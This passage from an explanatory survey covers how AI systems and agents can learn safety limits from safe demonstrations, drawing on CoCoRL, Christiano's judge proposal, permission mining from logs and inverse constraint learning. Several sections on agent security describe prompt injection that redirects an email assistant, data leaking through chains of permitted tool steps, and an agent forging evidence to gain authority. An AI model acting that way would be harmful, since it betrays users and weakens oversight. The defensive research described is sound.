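If all four rules were in its class, a learner that followed the subset principle would choose the last one. Yudkowsky rejects that rule because it isn't simple, and because an AI that accepted only the exact burritos it had seen could never make another. Taylor and colleagues likewise want a concept that is neither as simple as possible nor as small as possible. In learning-theory terms, they want the narrowest hypothesis in a class that excludes bare lists, but it is hard to say what else the class should exclude. Neither text gives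 a formula for trading simplicity against narrowness, and Taylor and her colleagues weren't sure that "conservative concept" refers to one definite thing.

They considered several existing techniques. A system could train a classifier and then make the object it accepts most confidently, but researchers had already found that this produces bizarre objects that fool the classifier. A second approach trains one program to make screwdrivers and another to tell them from real ones. This may demand too much, because the system may be able to detect the exact shade of paint on the real screwdrivers but have no paint of that shade.

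A reader of the Arbital page suggested that a conservative concept is just a classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives. Yudkowsky replied that every classifier is meant to avoid false positives, and that the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed. A penalty also applies only when the learner misclassifies a negative example, so even a heavy one can't rule out a concept that includes burritos with ricin if no burrito in the training data contained any.

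Taylor and her co-authors also mention defining the conservative concept as the set of items that are unambiguously positive, which avoids the trade-off. If "unambiguously" means that all plausible hypotheses agree, as in KWIK, this is the certified set.

Arbital also hosted a discussion of a related proposal, in which the AI keeps a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and makes the thing most likely to be one. The robot could choose its route the same way. If it considers its three hypotheses equally likely, the corridor is permitted with probability 1 and the lift with probability 2/3, so it prefers the corridor. If the corridor is blocked, a robot that keeps to the certified set stops and waits, while one that picks the most likely option takes the lift or the loading bay, with a one-in-three chance that the route isn't permitted.

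Yudkowsky warned against relying too much on conservatism, because a powerful system might search everything its narrow concept allows and find something dangerous. He suggested that the system could instead mark the unusual steps in its plans and show them to a human before acting. The certified set contains nothing dangerous as long as the target is in the hypothesis class, but it may if the target is outside the class.

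### A judge in place of a narrow concept

Christiano (2016), another alignment researcher, doubted that anybody needed to design conservatism into an AI. He considered a case in which a burrito is by definition whatever some judge would accept after enough time, and the AI earns its reward from that judge. An AI that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" could then earn a high reward by making only definite burritos, so ordinary training would produce caution. He felt "hopeless" about the alternative, in which people show the AI some burritos and hope that it extends the concept to new cases as they intended.

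Yudkowsky asked whether this judge could be tampered with, or fooled by poisons its builders had never heard of. Christiano answered that the judge might only need to be modestly more capable than the AI. If it examined about one burrito in a hundred, it could spend 50 times the resources on each. He thought some strategy would probably let such a judge succeed, and called finding it the biggest open problem for his approach.

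A judge supplies negative examples, so the learner no longer needs the subset principle. The two men disagreed mainly about whether anyone could build a good enough judge. Because as few as one burrito in a hundred is checked, the AI also has to be reliable when it makes them. The delivery robot has no judge and only its recordings to learn from.

### Safety on average

Neither Yudkowsky nor Taylor and her co-authors gave an algorithm. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, a 2024 conference paper by David Lindner and colleagues, presents Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), an algorithm for agents that have only safe demonstrations.

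CoCoRL describes the agent's situation as a constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the current state and the action together determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which may be random. A reward function scores each step, and there are one or more cost functions, each with a threshold. A policy is safe if, for every cost function, the expected total cost stays at or below the threshold. Later steps are weighted less in these totals, using a discount factor *γ* less than 1.

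The learner knows neither the costs nor the thresholds. It does have a list of features, which are measurements between 0 and 1 such as "the car is speeding" or "the car is off the road." The feature expectations of a policy *π* are the expected discounted totals of these measurements:

**f**(*π*) = the expected value of **f**(step 1) + *γ* **f**(step 2) + *γ*² **f**(step 3) + …

CoCoRL assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of the features. With unknown weights *φ* and an unknown threshold *ξ*, the expected total cost of a policy *π* is *J*(*π*) = *φ* · **f**(*π*), and the policy is safe if *J*(*π*) ≤ *ξ* for every cost. In a small environment, this assumption doesn't restrict the possible costs, because each combination of state and action can have its own feature.

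CoCoRL's demonstrations are policies that satisfy the same constraints but serve different purposes. For example, one driver turns left and another turns right, but both keep their distance from other cars. Unlike the method of Chou and colleagues, CoCoRL doesn't need to know the demonstrators' goals.

The algorithm relies on the fact that the set of safe policies is convex, which means that any mix of two safe policies is safe too. Suppose *π*₁ and *π*₂ are safe. Before it sets out, the agent tosses a weighted coin, follows *π*₁ with probability *λ*, and otherwise follows *π*₂. The expected cost of the mix is

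*λJ*(*π*₁) + (1 − *λ*)*J*(*π*₂) ≤ *λξ* + (1 − *λ*)*ξ* = *ξ*.

This works for every constraint at once, whatever the weights and thresholds are. In the earlier comparison of five hypothesis classes, the engineer had to assume that the permitted runs formed a convex set, but here convexity follows from how the process measures cost.

"Safe" is weaker here than in everyday speech, because the constraints limit averages. A policy that stays under a collision threshold of 5% may still crash. Ruling out crashes entirely requires a threshold of zero, which works because the number of collisions can't be negative, so no run can offset a crash in another.

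### Mixing policies and averaging paths

Suppose one recorded run passes a pillar on the left and another passes it on the right. The proof covers only mixing the two runs, which means the robot tosses a coin and then follows one of the routes all the way. Averaging them would steer the robot halfway between the routes and into the pillar.

CoCoRL, however, cannot distinguish between policies with the same feature expectations. If the only feature were the robot's average position to the left or right of the pillar, the mix and the collision would both score zero. Telling them apart requires a feature that records contact with the pillar. Both recorded runs score zero on that feature, so every mix of them does too, while the collision scores above zero.

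The delivery robot's momentum example has the same structure. Two of its three runs were at 2 m/s with 5 kg and at 4 m/s with 3 kg, and the hidden limit on speed times load was 12. Suppose the robot repeats the first run a quarter of the time and the second the rest of the time. Its average speed is 3.5 m/s, its average load is 3.5 kg, and the average of speed times load is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 12 = 11.5. This policy is safe because it only repeats safe runs.

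A steady run at 3.5 m/s with 3.5 kg has the same average speed and load as the mix, but its speed times load is 12.25, which is over the limit. If speed and load are the only features, the two have the same feature values, so CoCoRL certifies both. With speed times load as a third feature, it certifies only the mix. The guarantee therefore depends on choosing the right features.

### The convex hull as the certified set

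CoCoRL plots each demonstration as a point, with one coordinate per feature, and takes the convex hull of the points, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all. The hull consists of every weighted average of the points. Since the demonstrations are safe and mixing safe policies preserves safety, every policy whose feature expectations lie in the hull is safe.

Each flat side of the hull corresponds to a linear inequality, which has the form of a cost with a threshold. The hull therefore defines a new constrained decision process with known constraints. Given a new reward, such as one for driving straight on, any standard algorithm for constrained problems can search for the best policy inside the hull. The inferred constraints may not resemble the true ones, and there may be more or fewer of them.

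The paper also proves that no larger set has the same guarantee. For any policy outside the hull, some set of costs and thresholds would make every demonstration safe and that policy unsafe. This is because the hull's sides have the form of constraints, so the true permitted set could be exactly the hull, which would make every policy outside it unsafe.

This is the geometric form of the rule about closure under intersection. The hypotheses are the convex, flat-sided regions that linear constraints can produce. The hull of the demonstrations is one of these regions and lies inside every other region that fits, so it is both the narrowest hypothesis and the certified set. An agent using CoCoRL can follow the subset principle without the risk the robot took with the lift.

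### Two demonstrations and three verdicts

Suppose two features are scaled so that 1 means "all the time." One demonstrated policy has the values (0.2, 0.6) and the other (0.6, 0.2). Their hull is the straight line between them. An equal mix of the two policies has the values (0.4, 0.4), which lie halfway along that line, so CoCoRL certifies the mix.

CoCoRL doesn't certify (0.1, 0.1) as safe, because it has no information about whether more or less of a feature is harmful. The weights in a cost can be negative as well as positive. If the features are time spent speeding and time spent too close to other cars, a policy with less of both must be safer. But the features might instead be the time that a robot's warning light is on and the time that its beeper is on, with a rule that the two must add up to at least 0.8. Both demonstrations satisfy that rule, and (0.1, 0.1) breaks it.

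An engineer who knows that having less of either feature is never harmful can add that assumption, and every point below and to the left of a certified point is then also certified. With the same two demonstrations, the certified set grows from a line, which has no area, to the region where each feature is at most 0.6 and their sum is at most 0.8. This region includes (0.1, 0.1), and its area is 0.6 × 0.6 − ½ × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.28, more than a quarter of all possible values.

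So far, the demonstrators have only needed to be safe, not good at their tasks. If each of them also chose the best safe policy for some purpose, CoCoRL can prove that certain policies are unsafe. For example, the point (0.1, 0.7) lies on the line from (0.6, 0.2) through (0.2, 0.6), beyond the second point. The first demonstrator preferred (0.2, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.2), so if rewards are weighted sums of the features, (0.1, 0.7) would have given that demonstrator an even higher reward. Since the demonstrator chose (0.2, 0.6) instead, (0.1, 0.7) must be unsafe. This argument fails if the demonstrator had no preference between the two demonstrated policies, so the theorem excludes that case.

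With optimal demonstrators, (0.4, 0.4) is certainly safe, (0.1, 0.7) is certainly unsafe, and (0.1, 0.1) remains undecided. The paper suggests that a learner could start from the undecided policies when asking for more demonstrations. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) developed a learner that asks for demonstrations, though it uses a different model of the constraints. It chooses start and goal positions for which a new demonstration should be informative. In simulations and hardware experiments, it located the constraints more accurately than a method that picked these positions at random. Other work, including *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026), relies on optimality from the outset.

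### What near-optimal demonstrations add

A hull can be perfectly safe but nearly useless, for example if all the demonstrators drive the same way. To show that the hull will grow large enough, the paper has to assume more about the demonstrators.

| Result | What the demonstrations must be |
|---|---|
| Every policy in the hull is safe | safe |
| No larger set is guaranteed to be safe | safe |
| With feature values estimated from recordings, a violation is unlikely to exceed a chosen size | safe |
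| Certain policies outside the hull are unsafe | safe and optimal |
| The best policy in the hull eventually does as well as the best safe policy | safe and optimal or nearly so |

The third result is needed because researchers usually have to estimate a policy's feature expectations from recorded runs. Errors in the estimates can push the hull slightly beyond the true limits. More recordings reduce the errors, but halving the tolerated violation takes four times as many. A researcher who can't tolerate any violation can keep only the points that lie in the hull for every possible set of true values within the margins of error. These points are again the intersection of all the candidates, and with few recordings there may be none.

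The last result assumes that rewards are weighted sums of the features. The best safe policy for any reward is then at a corner of the true permitted set, so an optimal demonstrator reveals a corner. Once the demonstrations include the best corner for a new reward, the agent loses nothing by staying in the hull. The proof also assumes that new rewards come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards, so the corners the agent is most likely to need are also the ones demonstrated most often.

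For a permitted set with four corners, 146 demonstrations are enough to bring the chance of any loss down to 10%, according to the paper's formula. That number covers the worst case, in which some corners matter only rarely. If all four were equally likely to matter, nine demonstrations would be enough.

The guarantee is much weaker for demonstrators who are only roughly optimal, choosing better policies with exponentially higher probability than worse ones. With the same four corners, two features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a moderate amount of randomness (*β* = 1 in the paper), the formula requires about 1.8 billion demonstrations. The proof also treats the probability density at a corner as the probability of landing exactly on it, which is zero where policies vary continuously. The demonstrations can get ever closer to the corner, so the loss still shrinks, but it may never reach zero.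 Neither the weaker guarantee nor the problem in the proof affects the safety results.

### Tests in grids and at an intersection

The paper compares CoCoRL with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would make the demonstrated behavior optimal. It first shows why this can be unsafe. Suppose a robot can use either of two corridors, and the residents tolerate it in each at most half the time. The only safe policy is to choose between them with equal probability. That policy is optimal only if both corridors have the same reward, but then always using the first corridor is also optimal, and that breaks the residents' limit.

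Adding one shared penalty for bad behavior to every reward doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one operator likes both corridors equally and another prefers the second by one point. An even split is optimal for the first operator only if the penalty is equal in both corridors, and for the other only if it is one point heavier in the second, so no single penalty works for both.

The first experiments used grids of 10 by 10 cells, with 20 goal cells that gave a reward and 10 restricted cells. Four constraints limited how often, on average, the agent could visit the restricted cells. The methods compared with CoCoRL included three versions of inverse reinforcement learning, one of which received the demonstrators' true rewards, and an idealized imitator that stored perfect copies of the demonstrated policies and picked the best one for each new reward.

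Lindner and his colleagues ran each test with 100 random seeds. They tested the agents under the original conditions, with new goals, and in a grid that worked differently. In the last case, the demonstrators had moved at random 20% of the time, and the tested agents always moved as they intended. CoCoRL remained safe throughout and approached the best safe score as the demonstrations increased. According to the paper, none of the versions of inverse reinforcement learning learned safe policies. (A figure in its appendix is kinder to two of them, which became safe with more demonstrations under the original conditions but earned less than they could have.)

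The imitator did exactly as well as CoCoRL under the original conditions and with new goals. A linear reward reaches its maximum over the hull at a corner, and every corner is one of the demonstrations, so choosing the best demonstration was enough in those two tests. CoCoRL did better when the random moves stopped. The copied policies then led to different cells and broke the limits, while CoCoRL computed a new policy whose feature values stayed within the old hull.

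The second set of experiments used a driving simulator with a four-way intersection. The constraints limited speeding and driving too close to other cars to 20% of the time each, leaving the road to 10%, and collisions to 5%. These thresholds were convenient for the simulation, but the collision limit would be unacceptably high on real roads. The demonstrations came from simulated drivers with various destinations and preferred speeds. To keep the problem simple, CoCoRL received only the four features used in the constraints, so it had to infer the limits but not which features were relevant.

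In one test, all the demonstrators turned left or right and the new task was to drive straight on. CoCoRL did this and stayed within the limits, while the imitator could only turn. In another, the other drivers were defensive in the demonstrations but aggressive in the test. CoCoRL again stayed safe and the imitator didn't. Inverse reinforcement learning got decent scores and mostly avoided crashes, but it often broke the speed limit and didn't keep the required distance. It did even worse on the new task, probably because the penalty it had learned was no longer the right size relative to the new reward.

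CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations before it scored well, and these results rest on only five random seeds. When the hull was small, the search sometimes found no policy inside it. The car then defaulted to stopping before the intersection and staying there, which was always safe but scored zero. For tasks with known rewards, the learner in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) instead weighs caution against reward. It may accept steps that could be unsafe if they make high-reward behavior much more likely.

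## Problems for an agent that stays inside what it was shown

CoCoRL's guarantee holds only if the features capture everything the constraints depend on and every demonstration was safe. An engineer can rarely be sure of either. Even when both are true, an agent that never leaves its certified set may never learn how much more it could safely have done.

### Features nobody recorded

Suppose the delivery robot's three runs were all at night, in empty corridors. The log contains only speed and load, so the narrowest rectangle lets the robot drive at 4 m/s whether a corridor is empty or full of people. If the true limit is 1 m/s when anyone is nearby, the permitted set isn't in the hypothesis class, because no rule about speed and load alone can express it.

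The engineer can add the number of people nearby as a third feature. It was zero in all three runs, so the narrowest hypothesis now allows speeds of 1 to 4 m/s, loads of 2 to 5 kg and no people. This is safe, but the robot has to stop whenever somebody walks past, so the operators record a fourth run at 1 m/s with 2 kg and two people in the corridor. If the hypothesis class still gives each feature its own range, the range for people widens to 0 to 2 at every speed, and the robot may now pass two people at 4 m/s. To prevent this, the engineer also needs a class in which the speed limit can depend on the number of people.

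Recording every feature just in case creates a different problem, because features that don't matter also become limits. Suppose the robot has 60 recorded runs and makes one more under the same conditions. On any one continuous feature, the new value is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 61. The chance that it is the lowest or the highest, and so falls outside the recorded range, is 2/61. With ten independent features that have no bearing on safety, the chance that at least one value falls outside its range is 1 − (59/61)<sup>10</sup>, about 28%.

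Similar limits appear in work on AI agents, programs that use a language model to determine when to run tools such as a file reader or an email client. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents software that learns an agent's limits from records of its normal use. In one example, a research agent may read files only between 07:33 and 20:25, the earliest and latest times in its records. A read at 20:30 would be blocked even though nobody had decided it was dangerous.

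Engineers therefore have to choose which features to keep. Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, worked with logs of how a company's employees used Amazon's cloud services. The logs contained 1,748 attributes, and most of the experiments used 15. Sanders and Yue dropped attributes that rarely appeared and an account number that was the same in every entry. Amazon's documentation confirmed that this number would never vary. Without such a check, the same filter would be dangerous for the robot, because the number of people is also the same in every entry of a log from empty corridors, and the filter would delete the feature that matters most.

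Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, describe an office assistant that some users ask to email a contact called Lily. In other cases, an attacker hides an instruction to email her in text that the assistant reads, which is called prompt injection. A list of approved addresses lacks the information needed to tell these cases apart, so it must either include Lily's address and let the attack through or leave it out and block the users' requests. Their system also records where each address came from. If that leaves the case unclear, a second language model compares the action with the user's request.

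This extra feature isn't fully reliable, because the agent's own language model labels where each value came from, and the system can check only some of those labels. It also gives little protection against a convincing forged invoice. Paying the account number on an invoice is normal behavior, so the source of the number doesn't reveal the fraud.

### Permitted steps in a forbidden sequence

The robot is allowed to take bleach to the storeroom, and it is allowed to take ammonia there. If it does both on the same day and the bottles leak, the chemicals produce a toxic gas. A certified set of single runs can't rule out this combination, because each run is safe on its own.

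*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarizes them together and emails the summary to a distribution list. The agent has permission for every step, but confidential salary data has left the company.

One remedy is to learn permitted sequences instead of permitted steps. Abaev and colleagues build a graph in which one tool may follow another only if it did so in a recorded run. This rule alone would be too weak. If one recorded run read the salaries and summarized them, and another summarized the news and emailed it, the graph would allow the agent to read the salaries, summarize them and email the result. Their example policy therefore also lists the whole sequences of tools that may come before each step.

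Covering longer sequences takes far more examples. Ten tools can form 100,000 different sequences of five steps, and 60 recorded runs of that length cover at most 60 of them. The tool names also don't show what the agent read, so summarizing and emailing a public report produces the same sequence as leaking the salaries.

Jiang and colleagues instead track the data. Each piece of data carries a list of the places it may still go, and a result made from several pieces may go only where all of them may. If salaries may appear only on the user's screen, while public figures may also be emailed, a summary of both may appear only on the screen. The result's list is an intersection, like the certified set, so combining data can never add a destination.

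In tests with five language models on 82 tasks, attacks succeeded between 25% and 68% of the time without this method and at most 4.8% of the time with it. The agents still completed at least 96% of the legitimate tasks. However, the method depends on someone correctly describing what each tool does and where each kind of data may go. In one comparison, it blocked every attack when experts wrote the descriptions, but only 27.3% of attacks when the descriptions were naive. It also wrongly blocked 45% of a set of harder legitimate tasks. Clearing the agent's history between tasks reduced this to 20%.

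A learner can also work out unsafe patterns from complete runs that people have labeled safe or unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) describes a model that does this and gives the agent a running summary of what has happened. An agent without the summary couldn't fully follow the constraints. The delivery robot can't use this method, because it has no recordings of unsafe runs.

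### One bad example

Suppose the robot hit a door while carrying 9 kg at 9 m/s, but its collision sensor was broken, so the log lists the run as safe. The narrowest rectangle that fits the log then grows from an area of 9 to 8 × 7 = 56, covering 1 to 9 m/s and 2 to 9 kg. Only 4 × 4 = 16 of that lies within the true limits of 5 m/s and 6 kg, so the other 40 is unsafe. Later safe runs can't correct this, because they can only enlarge the rectangle or leave it unchanged.

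The damage depends on the hypothesis class.

| Hypothesis class | Area before the bad example | Area after | Area outside the true limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible set | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Convex sets | 4 | 15 | 5.5 |
| Rectangles | 9 | 56 | 40 |
| Slower and lighter always allowed | 16 | 81 | 51 |
| Pure upper limits | 20 | 81 | 51 |

If one example run is bad, a robot that can guess any set adds only that run to its list. The classes of sets that let the robot generalize most from good examples also make it generalize most from the bad one.

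A company's log can contain bad examples, such as an employee looking at files out of curiosity. The company that Sanders and Yue studied let its users do anything, so its log may include actions that should not have been allowed. Their algorithm keeps adding rules until it has covered every logged event, including any misuse.

Abaev and colleagues assume that nobody misuses the agent while their software is learning, but as a precaution they suggest leaving out rare inputs or asking IT staff to review them. They found that weaker language models made planning errors that entered the records and led to worse limits. The method in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* tolerates a limited number of bad examples among the demonstrations.

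Discarding rare examples also discards rare legitimate behavior, because a filter based on frequency can't distinguish it from a rare mistake, such as the run that hit the door. Suppose a permitted kind of run, such as rushing a defibrillator to a patient, happens once in 1,000 runs on average. A log of 1,000 runs has a 63% chance of including at least one. If the learner ignores anything that happened fewer than three times, its chance of accepting this kind of run falls to 8%.

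Waiting for statistical confidence takes even longer. To be 95% confident that a kind of run breaks the rules less than 1% of the time, an engineer needs 299 examples without a violation, because 0.99<sup>299</sup> is just under 0.05. If that kind of run happens once a week, collecting them takes almost six years.

Repetition helps only if the errors are independent. If operators wrongly mark one unsafe run in 100 as safe, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that they mark three unsafe runs in a row as safe is one in a million. But a broken collision sensor would mark all three as safe.

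### Why more experience doesn't help

A child keeps hearing new sentences from other people, but the robot produces its own evidence. If it stays inside the certified set, that evidence never includes anything new.

Suppose the robot makes 1,000 more runs inside its rectangle, all of them positive examples. Every rectangle that contains the first three runs also contains this whole rectangle, so it contains the new runs too. The consistent hypotheses and the certified set therefore stay the same, and the robot learns nothing about its limits from the new runs.

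The set can even shrink if engineers keep relearning it from recent records. Sanders and Yue mostly used 30 days of logs. A task that comes up once a year will usually be missing from such a short record, and the employee will be unable to do it unless a broader rule allows it.

An agent that rules out an action before trying it leaves no record that anyone could review to see whether its limit is too strict. An employee who lacks a needed permission, by contrast, attempts the action, and the refusal appears in the log. An administrator can then decide whether the request was legitimate.

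### Showing, asking and forbidding

The robot's operators could record more demonstrations. If they know that the class consists of rectangles, they need only two runs, at opposite corners of the permitted set. But they have to know where the corners are and be willing to drive there. If a careful operator never goes above 4.5 m/s, the robot will also stay within that speed.

The robot could also ask. Suppose its motor can reach 12 m/s, and it wants to know how fast it may go with a 3 kg load. It already knows that 4 m/s is safe, so it asks about 8, halfway between 4 and 12. The answer is no, so it asks about 6, which isn't allowed either. It then asks about 5, which is allowed, and 5.5, which isn't. After four questions, it knows the limit is at least 5 m/s and below 5.5.

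This method relies on people answering carefully, since a mistaken yes becomes another bad example. It also takes up their time. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how much a system burdens users and how often it wrongly refuses requests, as well as which attacks it stops.

An AI agent may not know which permission to ask for. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends that agents start with minimal permissions and request more when they need them. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the tables of permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. About 30% of the tasks he constructed from Microsoft's tables, and 3.2% of those from Google's, had no single smallest set of sufficient permissions. These tasks have several narrowest hypotheses,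 like the triples {1, 2, *k*}.

For example, an agent that needs to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, could ask for either of two permissions. One allows 286 operations across 10 services, including some that change data, while the other allows 565 read-only operations across 27 services. Neither is a subset of the other, and which is safer depends on whether the user is more worried about damage or leaks. Xu suggests showing the alternatives to whoever approves the request.

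Some proposals let an agent earn permissions without asking each time. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), an agent gains authority as evidence about it accumulates, up to a ceiling that only the user can raise. This doesn't work as a security measure if the agent can manufacture the evidence. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also sets a ceiling, and the agent loses the extra authority when the evidence expires or no longer applies. Under both schemes, somebody still has to decide in advance the most the agent may do.

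Finally, telling the robot about a few forbidden cases may not give it any more freedom. Suppose the operators tell it that 7 m/s with 4 kg is unsafe. The narrowest rectangle is still consistent and still lies inside every other consistent rectangle, so the certified set stays the same. The same is true of every class closed under intersection.

In other classes, a negative example can make the certified set larger. Earlier, the robot knew only that it could use the corridor and at least one of the lift and the loading bay. If somebody tells it that the lift is forbidden, it can conclude that the loading bay is permitted.

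Negative examples can also expose errors in the log. Any rectangle that contains the runs at (1, 2) and (9, 9) also contains (7, 4). If the operators are sure that (7, 4) is unsafe and that the permitted set is a rectangle, one of the logged runs must be mislabeled.

### Permissions learned from employees' logs

Computer security researchers have measured, in some cases, how well permissions learned from past use work in practice. Administrators try to give each user only the permissions their job requires, which is known as the principle of least privilege. Writing permission rules by hand is slow, so researchers have developed programs that learn them from logs.

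These researchers also have to choose a hypothesis class. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, a paper about Amazon's cloud, assumes a policy should allow only the permissions observed in use. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014) compares the task to learning logical rules from positive examples, and lets the rules grant permissions that don't appear in the log.

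How much the learner generalizes matters a great deal when the log is short. The experiments in *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019) included logs with only about 7% of all possible requests. Rules based on user and resource attributes correctly allowed at least 40% of future requests, and in some cases 80%. They could therefore have refused up to 60% of the requests they should have allowed.

Sanders and Yue had much more data, with 4.7 million events from 38 users over 16 months. They learned rules from one period and tested them on the next. They counted a permission as needed but denied if somebody tried to use it and the rules would have refused, and as needless if the rules granted it but nobody used it.

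Their algorithm looks for attributes that often occur together, such as a particular user, service and region, and turns them into candidate rules. It scores each candidate higher for covering more of the log and lower for granting more combinations that the log doesn't contain. An adjustable weight sets the balance between the two.

In the main comparison, the strictest setting denied fewer than 2% of the requests people made and granted about 5% of the combinations nobody used. Another scoring rule, at one setting, denied only 0.02% of requests but granted 34% of the unused combinations. With 510 million possible combinations, even the 5% rate meant that the rules granted about 25 million that nobody used during the test.

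Sanders and Yue also tested a simpler method that gives users the permissions they have already exercised, without using other attributes. Their own method correctly allowed more requests after 30 days of data than the simpler one did after 120.

The low rate of denied requests may hide some serious refusals, because it counts every attempt equally. If an employee opens the same report 1,000 times and needs to restore a backup once, a policy that blocks only the restore is still right 99.9% of the time.

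### Permissions learned from AI agents' records

Fewer studies cover AI agents, and they measure successful attacks rather than unneeded permissions. Abaev and colleagues tested two applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent. For each, they learned limits from 60 normal runs, then tested those limits on 40 other normal runs and 10 attempts at misuse. Across both applications, the limits wrongly blocked 8 of 80 normal runs and missed 2 of 20 attempts at misuse. Half of the wrongly blocked runs had unusually long inputs or took unusually long, and the rest followed sequences of steps that weren't in the runs used to learn the limits.

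The limits also stopped six normal runs in which the language model had invented a file name or chosen an irrelevant tool. The researchers counted these separately because the agent had made a mistake. Even so, 14 of the 80 users would not have got what they asked for.

Abaev and colleagues' method doesn't always choose the narrowest hypothesis. After 10 examples, its rule for one tool's input accepted any text, and after 60 it was much stricter. Under the subset principle, a rule in a class closed under intersection can only become broader as positive examples arrive. This rule became narrower because the language model that helps write the rules overgeneralized from the smaller sample.

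A rule in their example appears to contain a superset error. They describe it as limiting the research agent to certain text files in two folders, but the pattern they print has a third option that accepts any text file whose path contains no spaces.

Sequeira and Iqbal's system learns from both normal runs and successful attacks, so it also has negative examples. On test runs from their own collection, the main version blocked 3.6% of normal runs and missed 3.2% of attacks. On tasks from two existing test suites, the same version blocked 35.6% of normal runs and missed 9.1% of attacks.

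| Test | Normal activity blocked | Unwanted activity allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Yue, strictest setting | under 2% of requests | about 5% of unused combinations |
| Abaev and colleagues | 10% of runs | 10% of attempts at misuse |
| Sequeira and Iqbal, own collection | 3.6% of runs | 3.2% of attacks |
| Sequeira and Iqbal, other test suites | 35.6% of runs | 9.1% of attacks |

The tenfold rise in blocked runs shows how much these limits depend on the examples. In the training runs, users usually gave at least one important detail themselves, such as the account to pay. In the other test suites, they often told the agent to find everything in a file, which looked more like an attack. Some of those tasks also used the tools in an order the system hadn't seen. A new agent has no history, as *PRISM* (2026) points out, so its developers have to set its first limits another way.

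## Inferring the smallest prohibition instead, 2018–2026

CoCoRL and most of the programs that learn from logs forbid whatever their examples don't support. In much of the research on inverse constraint learning, which infers unstated limits from demonstrations, the learner instead starts by permitting everything and adds only the prohibitions it needs to explain what the demonstrators did. This is the reverse of the subset principle, because it keeps the permitted set as large as possible.

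### Why a detour is evidence

This learner starts with everything permitted. Knowing that a demonstration was safe can't refute a superset error, but the learner also knows the reward, a score for how well each run serves the demonstrator's purpose, such as reaching a goal in few steps. A demonstrator who passed up a higher score probably had a reason, such as a prohibition.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 paper, gives an example in which a lion guards a bridge. An agent trained only to maximize its reward tries to cross, and the lion attacks it. If the agent had seen an expert take a longer route, it could have concluded that the bridge was off limits, even without knowing why.

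This is a form of indirect negative evidence, as when a child infers from never hearing "goed" that the form is wrong. Knowing the reward helps because the learner can calculate which behavior to expect.

Suppose the delivery robot has a recording of one trip across a small area of floor. The robot can move right, up or down there, one cell at a time, and never enters a cell twice.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
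|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Middle row | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bottom row | start | 1 | goal |

The shortest route crosses cell 1 and takes two moves. The recorded trip went through cells 2, 3 and 4 instead and took four. If the demonstrator wanted to make as few moves as possible, cell 1 was probably forbidden. The trip also avoided cells 5, 6 and 7, but any route through them takes six moves, so the demonstrator had no reason to go there.

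A robot that followed the subset principle, with every set of cells in its hypothesis class, would stay out of cells 1, 5, 6 and 7, while one that looked for the smallest prohibition would stay out of only cell 1.

### Scobee and Sastry's method

People don't always take the best route, so the learner needs some way to judge how surprising a detour is. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that demonstrators usually choose well but sometimes don't. The probability of a run *ξ* is proportional to *e*<sup>*R*(*ξ*)</sup>, where *R*(*ξ*) is its reward. If *C* is a set of prohibitions, the probability of seeing *N* independent demonstrations is

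*P*(demonstrations | *C*) = (the product of *e*<sup>*R*(*ξ*)</sup> over the demonstrations) / *Z*(*C*)<sup>*N*</sup>,

as long as none of them breaks *C*. Otherwise the probability is zero. *Z*(*C*) is the sum of *e*<sup>*R*(*ξ*)</sup> over every run that *C* permits.

The prohibitions don't affect the numerator, so the learner can raise the probability only by making *Z*(*C*) smaller. It does this by forbidding runs that demonstrators would probably have chosen if allowed, without forbidding any run they did choose.

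In the robot's grid, suppose the reward is minus the number of moves. Of the nine possible routes, one has two moves, three have four and five have six. With nothing forbidden, the demonstrator takes the shortest route 66.8% of the time and the recorded route only 9.0%. The learner then considers forbidding each cell.

| Cell to forbid | Share of unrestricted trips this removes | Probability of the recorded route afterwards |
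|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 87.3% | 71.1% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| 5 or 7 | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| 2, 3 or 4 | not allowed, since the recorded trip used it | 0% |

Forbidding cell 1 explains the detour best, so the learner adds that prohibition and repeats the calculation for the remaining cells. Choosing the best single addition each time, called a greedy method, may miss the best combination. But Scobee and Sastry prove that after *i* rounds, the chosen prohibitions remove at least 1 − ((*i* − 1)/*i*)<sup>*i*</sup> times as much probability as the best *i* prohibitions would. This fraction is 75% for two rounds and always above 63%.

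### Knowing when to stop

In the second round, forbidding cell 6 would raise the probability of the recorded route from 71.1% to 100%, because every other remaining route goes through that cell. But the only evidence that cell 6 is forbidden is one trip that did not cross it and had no need to.

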